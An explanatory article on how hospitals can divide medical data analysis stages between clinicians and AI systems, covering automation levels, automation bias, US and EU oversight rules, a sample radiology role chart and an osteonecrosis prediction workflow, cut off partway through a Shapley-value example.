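# Dividing medical data analysis between clinicians and AI: who should do which stage

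## Two kinds of medical analysis and the stages they pass through

Medical data analysis turns patient records, test results and images into findings about a disease or decisions about a patient. Clinicians once did nearly all of it, with statisticians helping on larger studies. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the same steps, so a hospital that buys or builds one has to decide who does which step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counts 977 of them since January 2023.

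A group of orthopaedic surgeons might want to know which of their patients on glucocorticoids (steroid drugs that reduce inflammation) will develop osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. The evidence is in years of hospital records. Someone has to clean those records, choose which patients to compare, look for risk factors, build a model that predicts the condition, check the model and report the result. An AI system can do much of the searching and model-building, but it may count every patient whose hips nobody scanned as healthy. A surgeon who knows the clinic is better placed to spot that mistake.

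For example, a doctor in an emergency department asks a breathless patient about their history and orders a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs. A radiologist reads the scan for a clot, the team lists other possible explanations, and someone decides whether to give a blood-thinning drug and, if so, gives it. Software can flag a suspected clot before the radiologist has opened the scan. But if the software has no record of the patient's bleeding ulcer last week, its output cannot reflect a fact that may rule out the usual treatment. Contextual information is knowledge like this, which the clinician has and the AI lacks.

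The surgeons are doing a records study and the emergency team a single-patient analysis. Both pass through stages, each a step with its own input and output, but the stages run at different speeds and fail in different ways. A records study takes weeks or months, and the team can return to earlier stages. In *AI, Humans, and Data Science*, Timpone and Yang (2025) divide data studies into six stages: defining the question, designing the study, gathering and processing data, running the analysis, working out what the results mean, and acting on them. They note that problems with the data can send a team back to the design stage. They were writing about survey and business research, but the surgeons' study follows much the same stages. An early mistake in such a study affects every later stage. A badly chosen comparison group produces a biased list of risk factors and then a biased model, however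 well the AI fits it.

In a single-patient analysis there may be only minutes to catch an error, and nobody can undo an operation. Records studies can also affect these analyses. The clot-detecting software in the emergency department came out of one, so the research team's choice of which scans to include can affect how the software performs on a patient years later.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

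Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a general way to describe these divisions long before current AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For the breathless patient, acquiring information means taking the history and doing the scan, and analysing it means working out what the scan shows. Selecting means choosing "clot, treat now" over the alternatives, and carrying out the action means giving the drug.

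A designer can automate each function in a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, when selecting a diagnosis, software might offer the radiologist several candidates, offer one and wait for approval, file its diagnosis unless the radiologist objects within ten minutes, or file it with no human involved. The radiologist's job is different in each case. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that it can add coordination work. A radiologist who receives a draft report has to check it and know what the software did not look for.

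Both kinds of medical analysis fit the scheme, though not perfectly.

| Function | Records study (many patients) | Single-patient analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Extracting and cleaning records; assembling the chosen patients | Gathering the history; obtaining tests and images |
| Analysing information | Finding risk factors; building the model; measuring its accuracy | Reading tests or images; listing possible diagnoses |
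| Selecting a decision | Settling which patients and risk factors to include; accepting or rejecting the model | Settling on a diagnosis; choosing a treatment or a further test |
| Carrying it out | Reporting the result; putting the model into use | Prescribing, operating, referring or discharging |

Some stages fit in more than one row. Choosing patients for a study is both a way of gathering information and a decision, and an AI that applies a physician's inclusion criteria has a much smaller role than one that writes the criteria. Listing possible diagnoses counts as analysis, but software that ranks them and keeps only the top five has begun to select among them.

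Medication reconciliation shows how uneven automation can be within one task. Staff compile the best possible list of what a patient takes, compare it with what the hospital has ordered, and resolve the discrepancies. Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, matched those steps to acquiring, analysing and selecting, and sorted 94 studies of AI by stage. In 92 of them, the AI only acquired information, mostly by extracting drug names and doses from free-text notes or by identifying pills in photographs. In the other two, it reached analysis by flagging mismatches between lists. No study used AI to resolve discrepancies, the step that most needs clinical judgement. The reviewers searched in June 2024, so the count excludes later studies. In 93 of the 94 studies, researchers developed models on existing data without testing them with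 users.

Authorised devices are used at later stages of the sequence. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (2026) sorted 1,357 FDA listings by what the AI does. Of the devices listed, 57.5% interpret images or signals, 28.0% offer decision support or prediction, and only 1.1% manage workflow and information.

Separately, devices differ in whether a clinician has to approve their output. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) examined 104 devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023 and rated 52% of them assistive, meaning that the user must confirm or approve what the AI provides. Another 27% supplied information, such as a measurement, for clinicians to use in their own decisions, and 21% supplied a decision, such as which scan in the queue looks urgent. These ratings don't cover how people use the devices, and a hurried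 user of an assistive device may approve everything.

For similar reasons, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, argues against giving a system a single autonomy label. One label can hide the differences between what the machine can do, how far the work proceeds without anyone's input, and who may override it.

### Who leads a stage

In a human-led, AI-assisted stage, the clinician directs the work and makes the choices, while the AI summarises, displays or suggests. In an AI-mediated, human-reviewed stage, the AI produces the result, and the clinician checks it, corrects it or sends it back. The terms come from *A Two-Phase Visualization System for Continuous Human-AI Collaboration in Sequelae Analysis* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reports work with a hospital on the steroid and osteonecrosis question. In a role transfer, the lead passes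 from clinician to AI or back, along with whatever one hands to the other, such as a list of selected patients or a draft diagnosis with the findings behind it.

A clinician can review a result without controlling it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separates an activity from the actor who performs it and from the authority to accept the result, redirect the work or stop it. An AI can therefore build a model while a physician keeps the authority to reject it. But whoever controls which options appear can steer a decision without having the final say. Approval is meaningful only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation in practice. Zheng and colleagues write about scientific research in general and have not tested their framework in practice, but their warning also applies to a radiologist who must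 sign many draft reports in a short time.

Surgeons who work with robots face a similar problem. *The robotic PIANO* (2026) proposes that every automated function have a stated handover plan, override rights and an accountable supervisor. It makes sense to write these down for any role transfer, including one between a database and a spreadsheet of candidate patients.

### Misjudging the AI, and measuring it

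In AI assistance, a clinician sees the AI's output but still makes the decision. This helps only if the clinician gives the output about as much weight as it deserves. Giving it too much weight is called automation bias, and giving it too little is called automation neglect. A radiologist shows automation bias, for example, by dropping a correct suspicion because the software marked the scan clear. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists working with AI make both mistakes.

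Neglecting an AI's output can waste a good tool. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study by Rajpurkar's team of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases. Giving the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average, and the team attributed this to neglect.

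Anchoring is staying close to the first opinion one sees. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a machine, since doctors can anchor on a colleague's note or their own first impression. An AI can also anchor. If a physician enters a suspected diagnosis along with the case, a language model may return much the same diagnosis, and the physician may mistake this for independent agreement.

To compare clinicians and AI at a stage such as reading scans, researchers usually start with two figures:

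Sensitivity = diseased cases correctly flagged ÷ all diseased cases

Specificity = healthy cases correctly cleared ÷ all healthy cases

Suppose 1,000 patients have the lung scan and 100 of them have a clot. Software that flags 90 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also clears 855 of the 900 patients without a clot, its specificity is 95%. It raises 135 flags in total, 45 of them false alarms, and misses 10 clots.

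The same sensitivity and specificity can produce a very different workload elsewhere. Among 10,000 people at a screening clinic, 100 of whom have the disease, such software would raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, more than five false alarms for every correct flag. Most such software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and usually raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what happens next, and above all on whether a person will look at the cases the software clears.

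### Dividing by stage, by order and by case

The most familiar way to divide an analysis is by stage, with either people or AI leading each one. Timpone and Yang recommend that people define the question and design the study, that AI lead the data processing and analysis with human guidance, and that people then lead in interpreting the results and acting on them. Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, have proposed divisions by stage for radiology, outlined in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In their "AI-first" model, the AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's record, then the radiologist interprets the images. In their "doctor-first" model, the radiologist begins the diagnosis, and the AI handles complementary tasks such as writing the report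 and recommending follow-up.

The clinician and the AI can also both answer the same question within a stage, and the designer then has to choose who answers first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, compared two orders. Some physicians entered the case into an AI system at the start and worked out their answers with its help. Others first wrote down their own answers using conventional references, then submitted them to the AI, read its opinion, and revised or kept them. In this trial, "AI first" means that the AI gives its opinion first, whereas Rajpurkar and Topol use the phrase for an AI that does an earlier task. The difference matters because anchoring is a more direct threat when the AI has already answered the question the clinician is about to consider.

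Case allocation divides the work by patient instead: each case goes to the AI alone, the clinician alone or both, depending on its features. In an example from RSNA, a screening system might clear the normal results itself and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists two other variants in Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal, one that assigns readers by risk and another that routes cases by complexity. Sensitivity is very important when the AI works alone. If the lung-scan software cleared patients without a human reading their scans, nobody would look again at the scans of the 10 people whose clots it missed.

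Departments can mix these arrangements. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that has AI review chest X-rays first overnight and switches to doctor-first reading when it teaches trainees. The same centre could let software clear the plainly normal films and send the rest to a radiologist, who would commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's. That plan divides the work by case and then by order. A trial comparing only the whole plan with ordinary reading could not separate their effects.

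## Criteria for giving a stage to the clinician or to the AI

Designers first tried to divide work between humans and machines by listing what each does better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, advising on American air traffic control, drew up such a list. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at working fast, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer could then give each task to whichever was listed as better at it.

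Lists like Fitts's go out of date. Fitts put pattern recognition in the human column, but software now outperforms most radiologists on some chest X-ray tests. Critics also raised objections that updating the list would not resolve. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, so asking which is better is often the wrong question. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex work, objected that the lists assume a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. If a hospital gives image reading to software, for example, radiologists have to take over the hard cases with less practice on the easy ones.

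Parasuraman and colleagues proposed testing a division of work rather than taking it from a list. The designer picks a provisional degree of automation for one of their four functions, such as analysing information, and asks how it would affect the people involved. Their mental workload might rise, or they might lose track of the situation, grow complacent or lose skill. If the design passes, the designer asks how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision or action would be. If the answer at any point is bad, the designer tries a different degree. These criteria might justify a high degree of automation for analysing scans and a low one for choosing treatment, because a wrong treatment does more harm.

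### Six questions to ask of each stage

Medicine adds two concerns to these criteria: information the clinician has that the AI lacks, and who is legally responsible. The criteria and these concerns together give a planning team six questions.

- Who is more accurate at this stage, on patients like ours?
- Who holds information that the other lacks?
- What does an error cost?
- Would anyone notice the error, and could they undo it?
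- What does the split do to people's workload and skill?
- Who answers for the result?

Whether a program is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. A program that often raises false alarms but rarely misses a collapsed lung may be good enough to move X-rays up a radiologist's queue, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. It would be a poor choice for writing the final diagnosis.

A hospital can sometimes supply information that the clinician or the AI lacks. If the AI has no data on a patient's bleeding ulcer from last week, the hospital may be able to connect the AI to the patient's record. The hospital cannot easily give it what a doctor learned by pressing on the patient's abdomen. Doctors can lack information too, since an AI can search ten years of notes that no emergency doctor has time to open.

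The cost of an error and the chance of catching it belong together. A simple count shows why:

Uncaught errors = cases × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches in time

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 reports and makes a mistake in 4% of them, and the radiologists who edit the drafts catch three-quarters of the mistakes. Ten mistakes get through. If another AI clears 1,000 films by itself and is wrong on 1% of them, ten errors also get through, even though its error rate is a quarter as high. The second AI's errors may also do more harm, because a missed tumour may not be found until it has spread, while a wrong date in a report is a nuisance.

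Research offers less help with workload and skill. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on workplaces in general and found only four on how firms divide tasks between people and AI. The review cites an economic model in which delegating decisions to an AI weakens people's incentive to develop their own judgement. A radiologist who reads only the films that software finds difficult might face a similar problem, and a trainee who does the same might never learn what a normal film looks like.

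Finally, the team has to name someone accountable for each result. When the six answers conflict, as they often will, a small advantage in accuracy should usually count for less than the risk of a serious error that nobody would notice.

### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

Most hospitals that use AI in radiology use it to assist the radiologist, with both reading the same image. In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Rajpurkar and Topol argued against making this the default. They write, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, that adding AI to radiologists' work does not always bring the expected improvement. In Rajpurkar's own experiment, for example, seeing the AI's output did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

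Rajpurkar and Topol argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves, so they rely on it sometimes too much (automation bias) and sometimes too little (automation neglect). They would therefore split the workflow into segments and give each to the party better suited to it. A radiologist who never sees an AI's opinion on the image cannot give that opinion too much or too little weight. According to RSNA, Rajpurkar and Topol also blame unclear workflows, worries about liability and payment systems that do not support AI. Separating roles could make the workflow clearer, but it would not change how insurers pay.

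Their three models depend on different answers to the six questions. In the AI-first model, the radiologist starts from the AI's summary of the record. This uses the AI's speed in searching notes, but it can let automation bias return, because it is easier for a radiologist to check a fact in the summary than to notice one that is missing.

Errors are easier to catch in the doctor-first model because the radiologist has just looked at the film when the AI drafts the report, and knows what the draft should contain.

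Case allocation could save the most reading time, but it needs software that can reliably identify clear cases. Cases that go to both the AI and the radiologist still involve the joint reading that the editorial criticises, so a department would have to decide how the radiologist should use the AI's output on them.

Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the models for dividing work to blur, according to Radiology Business, and expect departments to adapt the models to local preferences and types of scan. They presented no results from departments that had adopted their framework, and asked for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which gives him a commercial interest in how radiologists use such software.

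### The case for AI teammates

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University's radiology department, argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. It criticises the ambition to build systems that diagnose and treat patients on their own, and is not a reply to Rajpurkar and Topol. It favours having the AI pull data together, look for patterns and do repetitive paperwork, while the clinician supplies context, ethical judgement and oversight and remains accountable.

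Researchers at Stanford built a diagnostic system by choosing the best-performing AI agent for each subtask. It reached the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better. The experiment divided work among AI agents, so it cannot show what happens when an AI and a radiologist share the work. Still, it suggests that assigning each stage to whichever party is most accurate at it may not give the best overall result. Each extra split also adds a handover where information can be lost.

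The commentary's argument about AMIE, Google's chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses, is weaker. AMIE outscored primary care physicians in simulated consultations, and the commentary's objection is that AMIE cannot prescribe drugs, order tests or take responsibility. Those are mostly limits on what AMIE is allowed to do, so they don't show how well it would do the work.

The two positions are closer in practice than their titles suggest. The commentary's examples of good teamwork include software that writes up a consultation as the doctor talks and a system that prepares cases for a meeting of cancer specialists. In both, the AI does a separate task and a clinician uses the result, much as Rajpurkar and Topol recommend. *Beyond autonomy* also cites research in which experts gave up correct judgements after an AI disagreed with them, which is a reason to keep the clinician's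 and the AI's opinions separate, at least at first.

It even accepts full automation for low-risk, high-volume classification. Its example is ChestLink, software certified in Europe that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Whether that work is low-risk depends on the patients, though. Wrongly reporting an X-ray as normal matters more for a smoker who is coughing blood than for a healthy work visa applicant.

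### Matching the AI's role to risk and complexity

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a more systematic way to choose, rating each task by the harm an error could do and by how ambiguous and demanding the work is. An AI can do simple, low-risk tasks by itself. On complex tasks with little at stake, it works as a partner. On routine tasks that are dangerous to get wrong, such as dispensing medication, people supervise the AI closely. On tasks that are both complex and dangerous, people lead and the AI challenges their reasoning.

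They put medical diagnosis in this last group. The AI gives a second opinion to catch what the doctor missed, and the doctor still makes the decision. They draw on work by Dai and Singh, who found that the best use of AI depends on the patient's risk. For low-risk patients, an AI that screens first reduces unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, an AI that checks after the specialist cuts missed diagnoses by about 38% to 68% compared with using no AI. For some patients in between, whose diagnosis is the most uncertain, using no AI works best.

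That last finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Afroogh and colleagues write that nothing justifies leaving AI out of a task completely, yet they advise against using it for these uncertain patients. They also choose roles mainly from features of the task, although the pooled experiments they cite found that whether the person or the AI was better at it mattered more. And "medical diagnosis" is too broad for a hospital to assign as a single task. Finding the previous X-ray is simple, but deciding whether a shadow has grown since then may not be.

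Their framework is also untested in particular professions. It does consider what patients and staff want, which accuracy figures don't measure. A patient may prefer to hear a cancer diagnosis from a doctor even if software diagnoses more accurately.

### What clinicians want to keep

Clinicians in two recent interview studies favoured similar divisions of work with AI. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI that can plan and carry out several steps by itself. Most were comfortable handing over scheduling, documentation and coordination, but they worried more about tasks involving risk, uncertainty or professional judgement. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, interviewed 23 health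 workers in China who already used AI tools. These workers were content to let AI process basic data and produce preliminary reports, but wanted to keep the patient interview, the physical examination and the final decision.

One nurse in the German interviews said of the workload, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Staff expected to spend some of the time they saved checking the system's output. Another nurse thought it would be hard to stop thinking about work after a shift while the AI kept running in the background. A physician pointed out that the doctor would still be responsible if something went wrong and could not blame the AI.

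Both groups were small, and the clinicians Mache and colleagues interviewed were volunteers who were mostly imagining systems they had not used. Their preferences do not show who would do a task better, but a hospital should still take those preferences seriously because clinicians would have to check the output and explain it to patients.

### What US and EU law leave to a professional

US device rules do not contain a list of tasks that only a doctor may do. The states license doctors, and the FDA oversees medical devices, so much depends on whether a piece of software counts as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains when software for health professionals does not. The software must meet four conditions:

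- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks it. Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition. The FDA reasons that professionals in a hurry have too little time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias.

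FDA oversight can differ between two neighbouring stages. If a program uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with one recommended diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate, the program meets the other conditions, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. If the program analyses the image to produce the findings itself, the usual oversight applies. The policy on single recommendations is looser than before. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered a single answer instead of a list.

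Software that counts as a medical device can be authorised to produce results without a human approving each one. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the retina, without a specialist interpreting them, to determine whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. But authorisation covers a particular use, so software authorised to work alongside a radiologist is not automatically authorised to replace one.

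The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight. It treats AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, and its rules apply on top of existing device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the original 2024 wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

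Neither article requires a doctor to sign off each result. Article 14 makes oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's emphasis on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier can warn radiologists about over-reliance but cannot give them more time per film.

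These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their start to 2 August 2028. Devices on the market before that date must comply only if their design changes significantly from then on, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The oversight duty could become narrower. The amended text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows limits on several requirements, including human oversight, where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (LexisNexis, 2025) describes a separate package on device law, in which the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter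 obligations. A hospital planning a service for 2028 should check the detailed rules and the proposal before relying on the present wording.

Device approval also does not establish whether a department has divided its work sensibly. According to RSNA, Rajpurkar and Topol therefore want a separate clinical certification for AI systems, perhaps from independent bodies with clinical and technical expertise.

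### A role chart for a chest X-ray service

A hypothetical hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day for its emergency department, wards and local family doctors. It has image software authorised for use alongside a radiologist, a language model that summarises patient records, and a program that drafts reports from a radiologist's dictated findings. Its role chart might look like this.

| Stage | Who leads | What the other party does | Main reason | Who answers for it |
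|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting the film | Referring clinician | AI warns of duplicate requests | The clinician has examined the patient | Referring clinician |
| Preparing the history | AI | Radiologist checks key facts against linked notes | The AI can search years of records quickly | Reading radiologist |
| Ordering the queue | AI | Radiologist can move any film; none waits more than four hours | A mistake costs time, and a radiologist still reads the film | Duty radiologist |
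| Reading the film | Radiologist | AI shows its findings after the radiologist records an opinion | A miss is costly and easy to overlook | Reading radiologist |
| Settling a serious disagreement | Second radiologist | AI highlights the disputed area | A fresh reader has no opinion to defend | Second radiologist |
| Drafting the report | AI | Radiologist edits and signs | The radiologist knows what it should say | Reading radiologist |
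| Passing on an urgent finding | Radiologist | AI tracks whether the clinician has replied | Delay can be fatal | Reading radiologist |
| Choosing treatment | Referring clinician | AI lists options from guidelines | The choice depends on the examination and the patient's wishes | Referring clinician |
| Arranging follow-up | AI | Nurse approves the list of appointments | The work is routine and easy to correct | Named nurse |
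| Checking the service | Lead radiologist | AI collects cases of disagreement | The AI should not judge its own work | Head of radiology |

The AI leads four of the ten stages, and in each a named person can overrule it. Summarizing the history is the riskiest of the four, because the radiologist may not notice if the summary omits something. The hospital can reduce that risk by always showing the exact wording of the referring clinician's question beside the summary.

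Changing one tool can change the chart. If the hospital replaced its drafting program with one that wrote reports directly from the image, the radiologist would be reviewing the program's reading instead of a write-up of their own. In the US, the new program would also be a device under full FDA oversight. The hospital would have to answer the six questions again for both reading and drafting.

The chart does not let the AI clear normal films alone, because the image software is not authorised to do so and nobody would see the films it got wrong. If the hospital later bought software authorised to work alone, radiologists could reread a random tenth of the cleared films. Suppose the software cleared 60 films a day and was wrong about 0.5% of them, or about 110 a year. The radiologists would find about 11 of those errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but about 99 patients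 a year would still have a missed finding on a film that nobody had reread.

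## Handing over from physicians exploring records to an AI building a model

In the osteonecrosis project, physicians lead while the team explores patient records, then an AI takes the lead to build a model that predicts the disease. Ouyang and colleagues worked out this arrangement with Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

Osteonecrosis starts when a bone loses its blood supply. Cells in the bone and marrow die, the bone beneath the joint surface cracks, and the surface may collapse. The hip end of the thigh bone is the most common site. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people taking glucocorticoids, the risk depends on the dose and the damage follows weeks to months of treatment. Glucocorticoids are hormones, so Ouyang and colleagues call the condition hormone-related. One department may prescribe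 glucocorticoids for a patient's lupus while a surgeon in another sees the patient about hip pain and has to piece together the history from scattered records.

### Seven requirements from seven experts

The researchers spent three months with six physicians and one data scientist. The physicians had experience in orthopaedic surgery, spinal cord injury and degenerative bone and joint disease. The data scientist came from the hospital's big data department and helped design patient groups. In interviews of about half an hour each, the experts explained how they judged the risk and timing of sequelae (later complications of a disease or its treatment). They also discussed who should do what at each stage.

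The experts described messy data, unclear risk factors and poorly chosen patient samples. They found it hard to see how AI models work and had little experience building or validating one. The researchers drew seven design requirements from these conversations.

| Phase | Requirement | Why the experts wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-led | 1. Summarise the records concisely | Older records were noisy and poorly structured |
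| Physician-led | 2. Find the target patients | Physicians usually start from a group, such as glucocorticoid users |
| Physician-led | 3. Show each patient's medical events in detail | They worried that subjective interpretation would bias the information |
| Physician-led | 4. Identify risk factors | The model needs features that separate patients with and without the complication |
| AI-built | 5. Extract and display positive and negative samples automatically | Their existing way of matching patients had weaknesses |
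| AI-built | 6. Make the model transparent and interpretable | They wanted to check it and learn about risk factors |
| AI-built | 7. Let physicians take part, give feedback and repeat the process | They needed to trace every choice of patients, features and model |

Ouyang and colleagues call the second phase "AI-Built, Human-Reviewed" when they list the requirements and "AI-Mediated, Human-Reviewed" elsewhere. "Built" is clearer because the AI's job is to produce the model.

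Most of the requirements concern what physicians can see and change. None specifies a level of accuracy or who decides whether the model is good enough to use.

### One analysis from start to finish

Suppose a surgeon wants to know which lupus patients on steroids are most likely to develop osteonecrosis. The surgeon opens a screen with three linked columns: demographic data for patients with and without osteonecrosis, their main diseases, and the steroids they took, grouped by how long each drug acts. Clicking on lupus narrows the group of patients.

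A second screen shows each of these patients as a symbol on a map, with similar patients close together. The software makes the map by compressing many features into two dimensions. Each symbol also shows how long the patient was in hospital and which types of steroid they took, when and in what dose. The surgeon can draw a loop around a cluster to study it. These maps show which patients are neighbours more reliably than they show the distance between groups, so a wide gap between clusters may mean little.

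The surgeon then opens individual records. Drug orders, laboratory tests and examinations appear on one timeline, so the surgeon can see, for example, whether a patient's blood fats rose after a dose increase. If this happens more often in patients who later developed osteonecrosis, the surgeon adds blood fats to a feature list. The surgeon decides which features matter, using data that the software has arranged and displayed.

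In the second phase, the AI uses the feature list and selected patients from the first phase to assemble the training data and build the model. The surgeon can compare the features of patients with and without osteonecrosis, and can add particular patients to the sample. Adding patients by hand can fill a gap in the sample, but it can also bias it towards memorable cases. *EXMOS* (2024), a study in which healthcare experts adjusted a model's training data, recommends offering both manual and automatic controls because users differ in how much control they want.

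The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the dose exceeded a certain level, and is trained on a different random selection of the patients. The surgeon reviews the forest's predictions and the features behind them, changes the feature list or the sample, and requests another model. A log records each round's training data and model performance, so the surgeon can go back to an earlier version.

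### What should cross at the role transfer

Software can fit a model from a feature list and a patient sample, but these leave out much of what the surgeon knows. "Steroid dose" could mean the highest daily dose or the total over a year. If the surgeon excluded patients with hip fractures because injury can also kill bone, the next person to use the model needs to know that.

*More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing "intermediate artifacts" for these points in an analysis. These are short records of the AI's analytical choices that a clinician can read without technical training and use to change what happens next. The paper's example is TempoQL, a language for extracting events from patient records, whose queries a clinician can read much like sentences in a paper's methods section. Language models were 2.5 times as likely to write a correct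 query in TempoQL as in SQL, the usual database language.

Readable records would also help when a surgeon hands work to an AI. For the osteonecrosis study, the handover might include the following.

| Item | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each feature | Highest daily dose, counting tablets and injections but not inhalers | The AI combines doses that are not comparable |
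| Time limit | Only records from before the first hip complaint | A feature gives away the diagnosis |
| Rule for positives and negatives | Positives have a confirming scan; negatives have a clear one | The AI counts unscanned patients as healthy |
| Exclusions and reasons | Patients with hip fractures, because of the injury | Staff later use the model on patients it does not suit |
| Patients already examined | A list of every record the surgeons opened | The team tests the model on patients who shaped it |

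The time limit matters because a mistake in it may not show up in the log or the performance figures. An order for a hip scan would predict osteonecrosis very well, since doctors order the scan when they already suspect it. A model that used such orders would look accurate but be useless as an early warning.

### Choosing which healthy patients to compare

Before the project, the physicians used propensity score matching to make their patient groups comparable. A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. A researcher might pair a patient who received high-dose steroids with one who did not, when both had an estimated 60% probability of receiving them. The two should then be alike in the characteristics used to calculate the score.

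One of the physicians pointed out that matching may not correct for selection bias or for variables missing from the records, and may exclude patients who lack particular characteristics. Patients with no close match usually drop out of the analysis, so if nearly everyone with severe lupus receives high doses, matching may discard most of the patients the surgeon cares about.

Ouyang and colleagues used hard negative sampling instead. A hard negative is a patient without the disease who closely resembles patients with it. For a 45-year-old with lupus, high steroid doses and osteonecrosis, a hard negative would be another 45-year-old with lupus and similar doses but no osteonecrosis, while an easy negative might be a healthy 20-year-old with a sprained ankle. A model trained on easy negatives can do well by recognising heavy steroid users, which is no help in a clinic where every patient takes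 steroids. With hard negatives, the model has to learn finer differences.

The method solves only part of the problem the physician raised. It keeps difficult comparisons in the training data but, like matching, can use only recorded characteristics. Another physician noted that the hospital does not know what risks patients face outside it. Heavy drinking can cause osteonecrosis, and two patients whose records look alike may drink very different amounts.

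Hard negative sampling is also risky in this disease because the patients who most resemble known cases are the ones most likely to have undiagnosed osteonecrosis. If they have never had a hip scan, the AI may train on them as healthy and learn not to flag patients who have the disease. A surgeon could catch this by checking whether the hard negatives had hip scans.

The choice of negatives also affects the score, because a model usually does worse on hard negatives than on easy ones. A performance figure therefore means little unless the team states how it chose the test patients. Ouyang and colleagues report that hard negative sampling worked better than the alternatives in their experiments and that a random forest worked best for the task, but they give no figures for either comparison.

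### Reading the model through Shapley values

The physicians wanted what one of them called "a clear understanding of how AI reaches its conclusions". The system uses a method called SHAP to give them estimated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

For example, suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient when it knows nothing about them. It predicts 30% if it knows only that their steroid dose is high, 15% if it knows only that they have lupus, and 45% if it knows both. The credit for the dose depends on which fact comes first:

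Dose added first: 30 − 10 = 20 points

Dose added second: 45 − 15 = 30 points

Shapley value for dose = (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25 points

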